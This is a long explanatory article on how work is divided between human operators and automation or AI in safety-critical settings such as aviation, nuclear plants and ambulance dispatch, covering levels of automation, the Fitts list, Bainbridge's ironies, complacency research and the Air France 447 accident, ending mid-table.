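# Dividing work between AI and human operators in safety-critical operations

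## What is being divided between people and machines?

Airliners, nuclear reactors, power grids, hospitals and ambulance services all rely on both people and machines. An autopilot holds an altitude while a pilot monitors it. Software suggests how urgent an emergency call is, and a person sends the ambulance. The machines' share of the work has grown for decades, and artificial intelligence (AI) is extending it to tasks that used to need human judgement, such as interpreting a caller's description of symptoms. People increasingly check what the machine does and take over when it fails. Human factors, the field that studies such arrangements, has developed terms for which part of a job a machine does, because "automated" can describe anything from a warning light to a driverless train.

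### Safety-critical work

An operation is safety-critical when an error in it can quickly kill or injure people or cause major damage. The definition includes speed because it limits what a human check can achieve. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues compared power grids, railways and air traffic control, with the help of the organisations that run them, in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*. The control rooms differ a good deal, but the decisions made in them are similar. Operators manage many interconnected parts with little time and uncertain forecasts, and they face disturbances that cascade or that no plan covers.

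Mussi and colleagues also describe a quantity from grid operation called the "last time to decide", which is the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. For example, an overloaded power line heats up, and eventually a protective device disconnects it. If that will happen in twenty minutes and a power station needs fifteen to change its output, the operator has five minutes to decide. Even a skilled operator can't serve as a backup if they need six minutes to understand the situation.

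Some organisations do hazardous work for years with very few accidents. Researchers who studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear plants in the 1980s named them high-reliability organisations. When something does fail, staff have little time to respond and the consequences are serious. Because failures are rare, staff get almost no practice with real ones, and engineers see too few to learn how often a human safeguard works.

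### Function allocation

Function allocation means deciding which parts of a job go to people, which to machines and which to both. Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues (2025), of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, review how the practice has developed in *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role…*. They reduce it to two starting questions: is complete automation mandatory, for instance for safety, and is it achievable? Few functions meet both conditions, so most work ends up divided. The oldest method of dividing it is a 1951 list of what people and machines each do better.

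In nuclear reactors, physical processes can take over work from operators, so the division is not only between people and machines. In large light-water reactors, the nuclear reaction slows as the core heats up, which prevents a runaway reaction and gives operators time to find the cause. Newer designs also use gravity or the natural circulation of coolant to keep the reactor safe in an emergency. But as Dickerson and colleagues point out, a valve that a maintenance crew left closed can prevent natural circulation. Even when an emergency requires no operator, mistakes by the people who designed and maintained the plant can still make it unsafe.

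The operator who remains now has a different kind of job. The commission's 1983 review of the subject, which Dickerson and colleagues quote, already described technology as "changing his function from that of continuous control element to that of supervisor".

### Levels, stages and degree

The best-known scale of automation comes from underwater engineering. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. Divers were reaching the limits of safe depth and fully autonomous robots did not exist, so the practical option was a computer that could do short tasks alone under a person's direction. One arm at the same MIT laboratory could unscrew a nut. The operator recorded where the nut was, and the arm gripped it, turned it half a circle and pulled. If the arm met resistance, meaning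 the nut was still on the bolt, the program repeated these steps.

Sheridan and Verplank set out ten levels for sharing a decision between a person and a computer. They are as follows, in the wording now in common use.

| Level | What the computer does | What is left to the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Chooses and acts |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Chooses and acts |
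| 4 | Suggests one option | Accepts it or finds another, and acts |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approves or refuses |
| 6 | Acts after a fixed time unless the person objects | Can veto |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Can react afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | Can ask |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it | Waits for a report that may not come |
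| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | Nothing |

The scale deals with choosing an action and carrying it out, but says little about the work that comes before, such as noticing that something is wrong. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) covers that earlier work too by splitting mental work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have a different level of automation. For example, a machine may make a diagnosis automatically while a doctor chooses the treatment unaided.

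Stages and levels together determine the degree of automation, or how much is automated overall. The degree rises when the machine gains authority within a stage or moves into a later one. A system that sorts alarms and recommends a response has a higher degree than one that only sorts them.

Degrees of automation can be ranked but have no unit, so nobody can show that one system is twice as automated as another. Some pairs of systems cannot even be ranked. For example, one program might silently filter all incoming data, while another filters nothing but lists possible actions. The first has more authority at an early stage, the second has a little at a late one, and there is no agreed way to weigh these against each other. Any general claim about "more automation" therefore holds only for systems that can be ranked.

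### Three jobs for the person

The ten levels give the operator roughly three jobs. At levels 1 to 4 the person does the task, perhaps with advice. At level 5 the person approves each machine action before it happens. From level 6 the person supervises and can intervene, though by level 8 that power means little because the supervisor may never learn of the action. A five-level scale that Endsley and Kiris published in 1995 divides the work at nearly the same points. According to a summary by MITRE, a US research organisation, the human decides and acts at the first two levels, agrees to the system's decision at the third, can only veto it at the fourth and does nothing at the fifth.

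When a machine needs human approval to act, the operator has more authority than a supervisor but may not know much more, so approval may be a less safe middle option than it looks. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) groups accepting or rejecting a computer's actions with passive monitoring, because both remove the operator from direct, real-time control. Someone who approves a plan without having built it has usually seen less of the evidence, and fewer of the alternatives, than someone who had to make one.

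### Situation awareness and the loop

The approver and the supervisor both need situation awareness. The researcher Mica Endsley gave the standard definition in 1988. It has three levels, which are separate from the levels of automation: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and foreseeing what comes next. For example, a pilot sees that the aircraft is climbing through 9,600 feet, understands that the autopilot has begun to level off for the assigned 10,000, and foresees that the aircraft will stay below the traffic overhead.

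The middle level is easy to lose with automation, because the pilot has to understand the machine as well as the aircraft. An article in the aviation safety magazine HindSight (2024) uses this transition, known as altitude capture, as an example. Airlines work hard to teach pilots the sequence of states that the automation passes through, but pilots still sometimes lose track, and can then be wrong about what the autopilot will do next even if they read every number correctly.

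An operator who has lost track of the process in this way is out of the loop. The phrase has two meanings, and they lead to different advice. HindSight defines people as in the loop when they have direct control of the machine. By that definition, every supervisor is out of the loop, and only hands-on work can change that. The other meaning is based on awareness, and operators are out of the loop when they no longer follow the process closely enough to take over well. This meaning is more useful for judging a backup because a supervisor can be in the loop, and design and training can help keep them there.

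The design standard of the FAA, the US aviation regulator, is closer to the second view. It requires that users have an active role with meaningful tasks at every level of automation, on the ground that nobody can stay aware of a system by passively watching it. It warns that passive users may have poorer understanding and slower responses in an emergency, and may lose skill over time. Experimental tests of these claims have produced less consistent results than the standard's wording suggests.

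When an operator of the undersea arm grasped the control stick to take over from the computer, the stick's position no longer matched the arm's, and the mismatch had to be corrected before normal control could resume. An out-of-the-loop operator has the same difficulty because their mental picture no longer matches the system.

### One call, four stages

Suppose a woman rings the emergency number because her husband has chest pain. A call-taker answers, and a dispatcher sends and tracks the ambulance. In many places, one person does both jobs. In Copenhagen, medical dispatchers assess the patient and decide on the response, while technical dispatchers handle the vehicles.

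The first task is gathering information. *Strengthening the WHO Emergency Care Systems Framework*, a study of the Copenhagen service, describes a system that automatically transmits the position of the caller's mobile phone, though the dispatcher still asks for the location, and video that lets the dispatcher see the scene. Software can also turn the caller's speech into text. Getting the right facts from this caller is harder, partly because the caller is describing someone else's pain. Call-takers follow structured questions about symptoms, but *DispatchMAS* (2026), a study that simulates such calls, notes that callers are distressed, describe symptoms vaguely and may not share the call-taker's language.

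At the analysis stage, a machine could estimate how much danger the husband is in. *Predicting Critical Outcomes in Suspected Cardiopulmonary Emergencies Using Dispatch Narratives* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model built from 38,523 emergency records in Nanning, China, covering chest pain, breathlessness, fainting and similar complaints. The researchers trained it on calls from 2021 to 2024 and tested it on calls from 2025. In effect, they gave it pairs of patients, one of whom died at the scene or became critically unstable, and measured how often it ranked that patient as higher risk. It did so 68% of the time using age, sex and other structured data, 80% using the short notes that call-takers had typed, and 81% using both.

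The tenth of patients whom the model ranked highest included 791 of the year's 2,464 critical cases. Most of the patients in that tenth (78%) were critical, so a high score deserves attention. But two-thirds of the critical cases were outside it, so a low score does not show that a patient is safe. The model's best evidence was information that a person had drawn out of the caller and chosen to record, so a service that also automated the questioning could not assume the same accuracy.

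The next step is selecting an action. The software might list the available ambulances (level 2), propose the nearest advanced crew (level 4), or alert that crew in ten seconds unless the dispatcher objects (level 6). *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) identifies studies of models that prioritise calls and optimise ambulance routes. The dispatcher has to consider information missing from the data, such as a message the nearest crew has just radioed about a damaged vehicle, and is accountable for sending the last free ambulance to this address.

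Carrying out the decision is the easiest stage to automate in part. A computer can pass the address and notes to the crew and guide them through traffic, and an automated voice could read out first-aid instructions. Someone still has to find out whether the woman is following them and whether her husband has got worse. If his heart stops, the work returns to the first stage, because there is a new emergency to recognise. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, a review of the field, reports that people fail to recognise up to 25% of cardiac arrests outside hospital during the first call.

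### What learned AI changes

The autopilot that levels off at 10,000 feet follows rules that engineers wrote, and a manual could list its possible states. The Nanning model got its rules from data. Large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to produce text, can also do tasks that nobody specified in advance. Dickerson and colleagues observe that such systems are flexible in ways that early designers of automation never envisaged, and that some now match or exceed people at tasks once thought uniquely human.

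Even within one industry, AI has a wide range of uses. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026), an appraisal of language models in cars, covers voice control of the entertainment system, help with analysing hazards before a car goes on the road, and experimental designs that turn a spoken request into a control command. These uses belong to different stages and carry very different risks. The appraisal identifies two issues as critical, delay and whether the model's values match people's. Delay matters because a correct answer is useless if it arrives after the decision has to be made.

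Failures are also harder to foresee. Engineers can usually trace a rule-based system's unexpected behaviour to a rule, but a learned model may fail because the world has changed in a way no one coded for. In Nanning, the share of critical cases fell from 35.3% in the training years to 24.2% in the 2025 test year. The model still ranked patients well, but its predicted probabilities were poor. Li and colleagues call them acceptable, with a Brier score of 0.188. This score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Giving every patient the 2025 average of 24.2% would have scored 0.183, though the comparison is a little unfair to the model because nobody could have known that average beforehand. A service that sent its best crews whenever predicted risk passed 30% would be relying on these probabilities, which are the weakest part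 of the model's output.

Language models make checking harder because they can be fluent when wrong. A failed sensor often shows a blank display or an absurd reading, but a mistaken summary of a call may be as clear and well organised as a correct one. The checker then has to go back to the call itself, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary.

Researchers have so far been cautious about giving language models direct control of dangerous equipment, at least in building heating and ventilation. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026) found no study in which a language model issued safety-critical commands without human oversight. It also found no prototype with the protections this would require, such as a fixed fallback controller and independent sensors to monitor the model.

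New scales for AI systems borrow heavily from the old ones. *Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (2026) has four levels, from assisted to fully automated. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which traces its origins to Sheridan and Verplank, adopts a scale on which the user is first an operator, then a collaborator, a consultant and an approver. ARC's approver is told only about situations that someone has marked as risky beforehand, whereas the person at level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 scale approves every action. Both new scales have a single dimension, so a system's level does not show which stage of the work it has taken over.

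*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) distinguishes what a system can do from what an organisation authorises it to do, which the older scales did not. At the fourth of its five levels of permission, people set goals and limits in advance, stay available for exceptions and no longer oversee individual steps. According to the paper, failures at that level come from errors in design rather than execution. The people responsible have then done most of their work before an emergency begins, much like the builders of a reactor that cools itself.

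## Can tasks be split by asking who does each one better?

A scale of levels describes how a designer has divided a job but doesn't explain why. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951) listed the strengths of humans and machines. Engineers still cite the list, usually called the Fitts list after the report's editor, the psychologist Paul Fitts. It suggests a simple rule: each task should go to whichever does it better.

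### The Fitts list

Ten psychologists wrote the report for a US board that was planning the future of air traffic control. Runways were the bottleneck, and in heavy traffic an aircraft could occasionally wait several hours to land. The psychologists considered four possible systems: fully automatic control, automatic control monitored by people, semi-automatic control with people performing the critical functions, and control by people aided by better displays and computers. To help choose among them, they listed what people did better and what the machines of 1951 did better.

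| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling the relevant part | Reasoning deductively, including computation |
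| Reasoning inductively, from cases to a general rule | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Measurements supported some entries. For example, pilots who had been blindfolded and disoriented took an average of 1.55 seconds to start correcting the aircraft once they could see their instruments, and an autopilot would have reacted much faster. The report acknowledged that other statements were little better than informed opinion. It suggested that people may cope better with overload because automatic telephone exchanges had broken down completely in disasters, when human operators could probably have put some calls through.

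The report mainly advised against dividing tasks according to this table. Fitts and colleagues thought people were poor monitors because they get bored and inattentive when little happens, and proposed that machines monitor people instead. For instance, equipment could prevent a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. They also warned that pilots who relied on the autopilot might lose manual skill, and that nobody could foresee what machines would later be able to do.

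The Fitts list stayed in use despite the warnings, and even though Fitts himself wrote in 1962 that the attempt to make a list had been "trivial and somewhat misleading". De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, attribute this partly to its simplicity and breadth, since eleven short statements cover both physical and mental work. The list also fits how engineers have mostly worked, automating routine tasks and leaving diagnosis and planning to people. De Winter and Dodou defend it as a scientific theory that explains such decisions, not as a design method. Their defence is fair, but it doesn't help a designer much. Engineers may have automated the routine parts of a job because machines did them better, and still have left the operator with a job that nobody can do well.

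### Jordan's objection

In 1963 the psychologist Nehemiah Jordan tried to explain why a decade of work on such lists had produced no usable method. He accepted the facts in them but objected, in a passage that de Winter and Dodou quote, to comparing people with machines at all. The comparison requires describing both in the same terms, and the available terms (speed, force, accuracy, storage) are those of machines. But once engineers can describe a human function that precisely, they can in principle build a machine to perform it better. A designer who keeps comparing will therefore eventually remove the person altogether.

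Jordan's alternative was to treat people and machines as complementary. People are flexible but inconsistent, machines are the reverse, and a system needs both flexibility and consistency. Designers then have to work out how to combine the two, and asking who does each task better doesn't tell them how.

De Winter and Dodou reply that the paradox does not apply to the 1951 list, because its human column includes abilities that nobody could describe mechanically, such as inductive reasoning. This was a good reply while machines needed an exact description of a task before they could do it. Learned models do not need one, so they can now match or surpass people at an ability that nobody understands. Jordan's idea of complementarity is also out of date, since it relied on machines having no flexibility at all.

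### Bainbridge's ironies

Jordan objected on logical grounds. Twenty years later, in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what happens to operators when designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to them. She drew mainly on industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft. She used "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances whose result is the opposite of what one would expect.

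Designers who try to eliminate the operator, whom they may see as unreliable, also make errors, and these can be a major source of operating problems. They still leave the operator every task they could not work out how to automate. These tasks may have nothing in common except that they are hard for a machine, and often nobody has thought about how to support the person doing them.

One of those tasks is taking over when the automation fails. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting in a few smooth actions, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may control the plant like a beginner. (Researchers have since measured this loss of skill among pilots.) Yet operators usually take over because something is wrong, which calls for more skill than normal running.

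Operators' knowledge also depends on practice. People learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the results, and they remember what they use often. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. Operators also need to know the plant's current state. On manual plants, they would arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before taking control to get a feel for it. Someone who has to take over at once has no time to do this and acts on minimal information.

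Even motivated people can stay attentive for only about half an hour when monitoring a display on which almost nothing happens. The plant therefore needs automatic alarms, but someone still has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a written log does not ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

The irony that applies most directly to AI is that a company installs a computer because it decides better than the operator, then asks the operator to check its decisions. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The operator can't repeat the computer's work in the time available and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable, using the same judgement the company considered inadequate.

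The job left to the operator is boring but carries great responsibility, and it offers little chance to build the skill that would make the responsibility bearable. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch to manual control.

The remedies also have ironies. Companies train operators to follow procedures, then rely on their intelligence when no procedure fits. When a display makes information effortless to absorb, operators may remember less of it. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training because their operators get the least practice.

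Bainbridge supports these claims more with argument and scattered studies than with measurement, and some of the studies she cites differ in their results. In one, a computer aid made performance worse because operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work. In another, people controlling a single variable did better by hand, but in a complex cockpit simulator they did better with an autopilot. Her ironies explain why the remaining human job is hard, but they do not show that automation makes an operation less safe overall, since a reliable machine may prevent more accidents than clumsy takeovers cause.

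As de Winter and Dodou point out, the 1951 report had already covered several of the ironies, including fading skills, poor monitoring and the difficulty of taking over without having followed the traffic. Bainbridge connected them by arguing that splitting tasks by ability itself takes away the operator's practice. *The ironies of ‘human factors’* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends the idea to the main tools of the human factors field, including training and procedures, which can also worsen the problems they are supposed to solve.

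### Does the rest of the work stay the same?

Dekker and Woods (2002) argue in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* that automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. (MABA-MABA is short for "men are better at, machines are better at".) They therefore reject the assumption behind splitting a job by ability, which is that a machine can take one task and leave the others as they were. They also argue that no count of who does which task can predict automation's effects. Instead of asking who does what, they would ask of people and machines, "How do we make them get along together?"

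Software can write down every word of an emergency call faster than a call-taker can type, so a comparison of abilities favours the software. But a call-taker who types notes is also deciding which facts matter, and that may prompt the next question. With a full transcript, the call-taker may stop selecting facts and start correcting the software's errors. A risk model trained on short typed notes, like the one in Nanning, would then receive a different kind of text. Automating only the typing can therefore change the questioning and the risk assessment too.

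### Why designers still compare

Someone building a control room still has to decide what to automate. De Winter and Dodou argue that theories of complementarity don't explicitly answer that question, and are hard to test because they predict so little. They cite Gavan Lintern, who wrote in response to Dekker's work that nobody who wants to work with engineers can seriously abandon function allocation. In *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, Cummings (2014) writes that allocating roles is critical to designing an effective system, and that the field had made little progress on it in more than sixty years.

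Not all the critics think rational allocation is hopeless. Sheridan, Hancock and colleagues (1998), in *Can the allocation of function between humans and machines ever be done*, summarise a formal debate on the motion that allocation can never be done rationally. David Woods, who later co-wrote the attack on MABA-MABA lists, spoke against the motion. He may not have been arguing his own view, but a critic can consistently reject the lists and still want a reasoned method.

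Comparing human and machine ability is also enough to settle some cases. Bainbridge says that when a failure develops within seconds, as it can in a pressurised-water reactor, the response must be automatic. Humans are too slow to respond in time, and teamwork does not change that. She adds that if engineers cannot make the automatic response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant.

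Comparing people and machines on each task works best for ruling out assignments. It can show that a person is too slow for a task, or that a machine is too unreliable. When both could do the task, the comparison doesn't show how handing it over will affect the rest of the job. It also needs data. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study automation in complex plants, note that the 1951 report called for a research programme to measure people and machines on the same tasks, and that the call had to be renewed in 1985.

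### Designing for interdependence

An alternative is to ask how people and machines depend on each other. *A rose by any other name...would probably be given an acronym* (Hoffman, Feltovich and colleagues, 2002) proposed an "un-Fitts list", which pairs the limits of machines with the human abilities that make up for them. For example, a machine has a poor sense of context, so people have to keep its behavior suited to the situation.

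Coactive design, which Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues developed for robots, is a procedure for applying this idea. Designers break a job into small steps and ask, for each one, who could perform it and who could help. They then work out what the partners must be able to do for that help to work. Each must be able to see what the other is doing (observability), predict what it will do next (predictability) and redirect it (directability).

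Dickerson and colleagues illustrate task allocation with a burst tube in a nuclear plant's steam generator, where hot water from the reactor turns separate water into steam. The reactor normally shuts down automatically, and the operator shuts it down if the automatic system fails. The operator then follows a procedure to isolate the damaged generator, closing valves and redirecting cooling water to the other generators, while natural circulation carries heat away from the core. Dickerson and colleagues suggest that automation could take over the isolation steps and leave the operator free for harder decisions.

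The Fitts list supports that suggestion, because the steps are quick and routine. Coactive design adds requirements for how the operator and the automation work together. If the automation picks the wrong generator, the operator can correct it only if the display shows which generator it has chosen and on what evidence (observability), which valve it will close next (predictability), and how to stop it without shutting off every other automatic function (directability). The automation also needs to register any valve the operator has already closed by hand. These requirements could change the allocation. If there is no time to show the operator the automation's choice before the valves move, the designers might automate the valves but leave the choice of generator to the operator.

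In *Augmented Cognition Requires a Psychologically Sound Human Role*, Zinsli, Kalt and colleagues (2026) start from the person's job instead. In their method, a team first records how people actually do the work, then designs a human role, and only then designs the interface. They argue that no interface can fix a role that a person can't perform. For each proposed AI function, the team rates how often the person would still use the relevant knowledge and whether they could still learn from experience. If the ratings are poor, the team changes the AI function and rates the role again.

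One example is a fictitious company that prepares quotations for heating and ventilation systems. AI could analyse the data from past projects and generate the requirements for a new system, but the person would then have to approve those requirements without the knowledge needed to check them, and would be less able to plan the system. The person therefore does the analysis. In the planning step, the person proposes options, the AI lists evidence for and against each, and the person chooses one and checks that it is feasible.

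The final design protects expertise but gives no AI support for analysing old quotations, even though the company wanted AI partly because it had too many of them for anyone to use. A real company might well reject that compromise. The case is invented, so it shows how the method works but not whether the resulting roles lead to better decisions.

### Current practice

Dickerson and colleagues reviewed 123 sources on function allocation and levels of automation published since 1983. About 39% used qualitative methods, such as expert discussion, 24% used quantitative methods, 27% used both, and the rest fit none of these groups. Quantitative methods had not become significantly more common over time. These percentages are only a rough guide to the field, because the reviewers skipped any search term that returned more than 1,000 results. They recovered some of the missed papers from reference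 lists.

Few of the sources mentioned the Fitts list by name, but most followed its logic. They assigned detection and routine work to machines and kept decisions for people, especially when the risk was high. Most also recommended moderate automation, at about levels 5 and 6 of the ten-level scale. At level 5 the machine acts if a person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless a person objects. At level 5, though, people keep the authority to decide but may get little practice at it.

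The newer quantitative methods let the division change during the work. In one assembly experiment described in the review, an algorithm first divided the tasks between a person and a robot according to what each task demanded. It then tracked the person's speed and errors, gave the robot more to do when the person fell behind, and restored the original split when they recovered. The system still compares ability, but it repeats the comparison throughout the job using current data on that particular person.

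### What AI progress does to the list

Machines first overtook people on the entries at the top of the human column. In *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List*, De Winter and Hancock (2015) asked 249 engineering students and 2,948 people online to judge again whether humans or machines were better at each of the eleven entries. The respondents thought machines were now better at detection, perception and long-term memory. The survey measured opinion, not performance, but Sheridan, in *Automation as alien*, agrees that sensors and computers have clearly overtaken people on many of the human entries. People were still better at improvising, inductive reasoning and judgement, but AI can now do part of each.

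The comparison between people and machines has changed most for inductive reasoning, which no machine could do in 1951. Machine learning is induction from examples, and AI systems now produce new results in mathematics, one of the fields that Fitts and colleagues used to explain induction. A rule that a machine has learned can still fail when conditions change, but so can one that a person has learned from experience.

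An AI agent built on a language model can try one approach, see it fail and devise another that no designer listed. The 1951 argument about improvising was that a machine would try only the solutions its designer had planned. In an emergency, though, an AI agent often lacks a body at the scene or permission to depart from the procedure. A paramedic can force a jammed door, and an airline captain has the authority to break a rule to save the aircraft, even if their ideas are no better than the machine's.

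Part of judgement is what the 1951 report described: applying past experience to a case that is not quite like any before. AI can now do much of this, at least where it has relevant examples and the right information. Dickerson and colleagues explain the preference for human decisions by saying that machines cannot yet develop and exercise judgement. That is out of date as a general claim, and most of the papers they reviewed are older than today's language models. The other part of judgement is choosing which harm to accept on other people's behalf, as when a dispatcher sends out the last free ambulance. Software might predict the consequences better than a person, but someone still has to be answerable for the choice, and the law often decides who.

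Being on the scene is an advantage partly because of the information it provides. Fitts and colleagues had a separate rule for dividing work between people, which was that the best-informed person should decide, close to where the information arises. Pilots knew about ice on the wings, and controllers knew about traffic across a wide area. Sensors and data links can now send much of this information elsewhere, so the advantage of being there shrinks as an operation adds instruments. The advantage is still large when only a frightened caller can see the key fact.

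The machine column is also less reliable for language models. Fitts and colleagues valued machines for giving uniform responses and for erasing information completely. A language model may give different answers to the same question, and removing one fact from a trained model is much harder than clearing a computer's memory. A designer who gives the model a routine task because "machines are consistent" is assuming that it shares a property of older machines.

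As a result, more of the human share of the work depends on authority, presence and accountability. Bainbridge expected something similar in 1983, when she wrote that people would stay involved partly because the public would not accept high-risk systems without them. But a person can be accountable for a decision without being able to check it. Zinsli and colleagues argue that checking gets harder as AI improves, because stronger models make errors that are plausible rather than obvious.

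## How does automation weaken an operator's awareness?

Automation can erode an operator's situation awareness even when every display works and the operator is conscientious.

### Attention, trust, passivity and missing cues

People can follow only a few things closely, and automating one task frees them to attend to others, which is usually the purpose. A dispatcher whose software tracks the ambulances can spend longer with callers, but may be slow to notice that one vehicle's position has stopped updating.

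A machine's good record can weaken an operator's awareness further, because each check that finds nothing wrong makes the next seem less worthwhile. Eventually the operator may check too little, which is known as complacency. Kaber and Endsley give the example of a Northwest Airlines crew that took off from Detroit in 1987 with the wing flaps wrongly set. The crew relied on an automatic warning to catch that mistake instead of checking for themselves. The warning failed, and only one person on board survived.

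Approving a computer's plan is more passive than making one. To plan a route, operators have to compare facts and work out what will happen next. When they only approve a route, they can read the same facts without connecting them.

Finally, the operator may lose cues they used to feel or hear. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 over the Pacific whose engine gradually failed while the autopilot compensated. A pilot steering by hand would have felt the aircraft pulling to one side. This crew did not know about the problem until the autopilot stopped compensating, and the aircraft then stalled and fell thousands of feet before they recovered it. Checking the instruments more often can make up for wandering attention, but it doesn't restore a physical cue that the automation has removed.

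### Mode confusion

Automation often has several modes that behave differently, and an operator can also be wrong about which one it is in, a problem called mode confusion. For example, a pilot can read every number correctly but misjudge an altitude capture because of it.

An ambulance dispatcher could also lose track of which mode the software is in. Suppose the software normally suggests a crew and waits for approval, but alerts the crew itself when calls pile up. The dispatcher may know where every ambulance is and how ill every patient is, yet wrongly believe that the software has already sent someone. To avoid this error, the dispatcher needs to see which mode the software is in and notice when it changes. A better map would not prevent it.

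### Experiments on checking and deciding

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people used a simple flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for system malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch the ones it missed. The routine's reliability either stayed constant, at a high or low level, or switched between the two every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people with the switching one.

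When monitoring was the participants' only task, they detected failures very efficiently, regardless of how reliable the routine was. The experiment therefore supports the first two mechanisms together, because people stopped checking a predictable machine when other work needed their attention. It does not show that people are incapable of monitoring, although we can't infer much about a night shift from half-hour sessions. Some of the reduced checking may have been sensible, since steering and fuel needed constant work. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reports that both experts and beginners become complacent, and that simple practice does not eliminate the problem.

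Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied the change from active to passive work in their 1995 experiment, the source of the five-level scale mentioned earlier. Participants made navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that gives advice by applying stored rules. When the system failed, people with lower awareness were slower to decide unaided. Their loss of awareness depended largely on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris inferred that passive processing was the most likely cause, but they could not directly observe how people were thinking; they only varied people's control over the decisions.

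Endsley and Kaber (1999) got a more complicated result in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*. Thirty students watched coloured boxes of different sizes move towards the centre of a screen at different speeds. They earned rewards for eliminating boxes and lost points for any that reached the centre. There were too many boxes to eliminate them all, so the students needed a strategy. The experiment used ten levels of automation, which differed in whether the person, the computer or both monitored the screen, proposed strategies, selected one and carried it out.

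Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two of them the automation failed three times, and the student had to work manually for a minute. In the other two, the experimenters froze the simulation three times and asked what was happening and what would happen next.

Automating the last step, carrying out the strategy, helped most while the automation worked. But when it failed, people who no longer carried out that step themselves recovered worse. In their 1997 account of the experiment, Kaber and Endsley report that recovery was slowest at two levels of automation where students queued boxes for the computer in advance. They suggest that these students were concentrating on future boxes and paying less attention to the current screen, which is the first mechanism again.

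However, students understood the situation better when the computer selected the strategy, or helped to, than when they selected it themselves. This was true even under full automation, probably because they had less to do and more time to look. Their answers about what was on the screen and what would happen next did not differ significantly between levels of automation. Students also understood the situation better at one of the two levels where recovery was slowest. So passive work does not always reduce awareness, and an operator who understands the situation may still take over poorly.

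The students knew the task, played for minutes at a time and lost the automation repeatedly. An operator who experiences one failure in ten years is in a very different position, and the evidence about such operators comes mostly from accidents.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. France's air accident investigation agency, the BEA, reconstructed the flight from its recorders, and its *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) gives the sequence of events to the second.

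At 2:10 a.m. the aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet through light to moderate turbulence. The autopilot was holding its path, and the autothrust was adjusting engine power to keep the selected speed. The flight-control computers were in normal law, a mode that prevents pilots from stalling the aircraft. (In a stall, the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift.) All these systems used airspeed measured by Pitot probes, small tubes that face into the airflow.

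The captain had left to rest eight minutes earlier. The copilot at the controls had 807 hours on this type of aircraft, and his colleague had 4,479. Both had been active. They had discussed the weather, warned the cabin crew about turbulence and just turned slightly left, probably to avoid clouds on the radar.

Then ice crystals probably blocked the probes. The table shows what followed. The right-hand column is partly inferred from what the pilots said and did.

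| Time | Aircraft and automation | What the crew appeared to understand |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects, then the autothrust. The computers switch to "alternate law", without stall protection. The aircraft rolls to the right. | They must fly by hand, but they do not know why. |
| 2:10:10 | The nose rises and the stall warning sounds briefly. | The monitoring pilot asks "What is that?" Neither pilot mentions a stall. |
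| 2:10:16 | The displayed speeds are wrong. The nose keeps rising. | Both notice a problem with the speeds, and the monitoring pilot mentions alternate law. Neither calls for the matching procedure. |
| After 2:10:25 | The aircraft is climbing fast, at up to 7,000 feet a minute. | The monitoring pilot notices the climb and tells his colleague to descend. The colleague lowers the nose, but not enough. |
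| 2:10:51 | The stall warning starts again and lasts 54 seconds. | Neither pilot mentions it. The flying pilot applies full thrust and raises the nose. |
| About 2:11:42 | The captain returns. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute, and the stall warning stops. | The copilots say they have lost control. The monitoring pilot says he does not understand the situation. |
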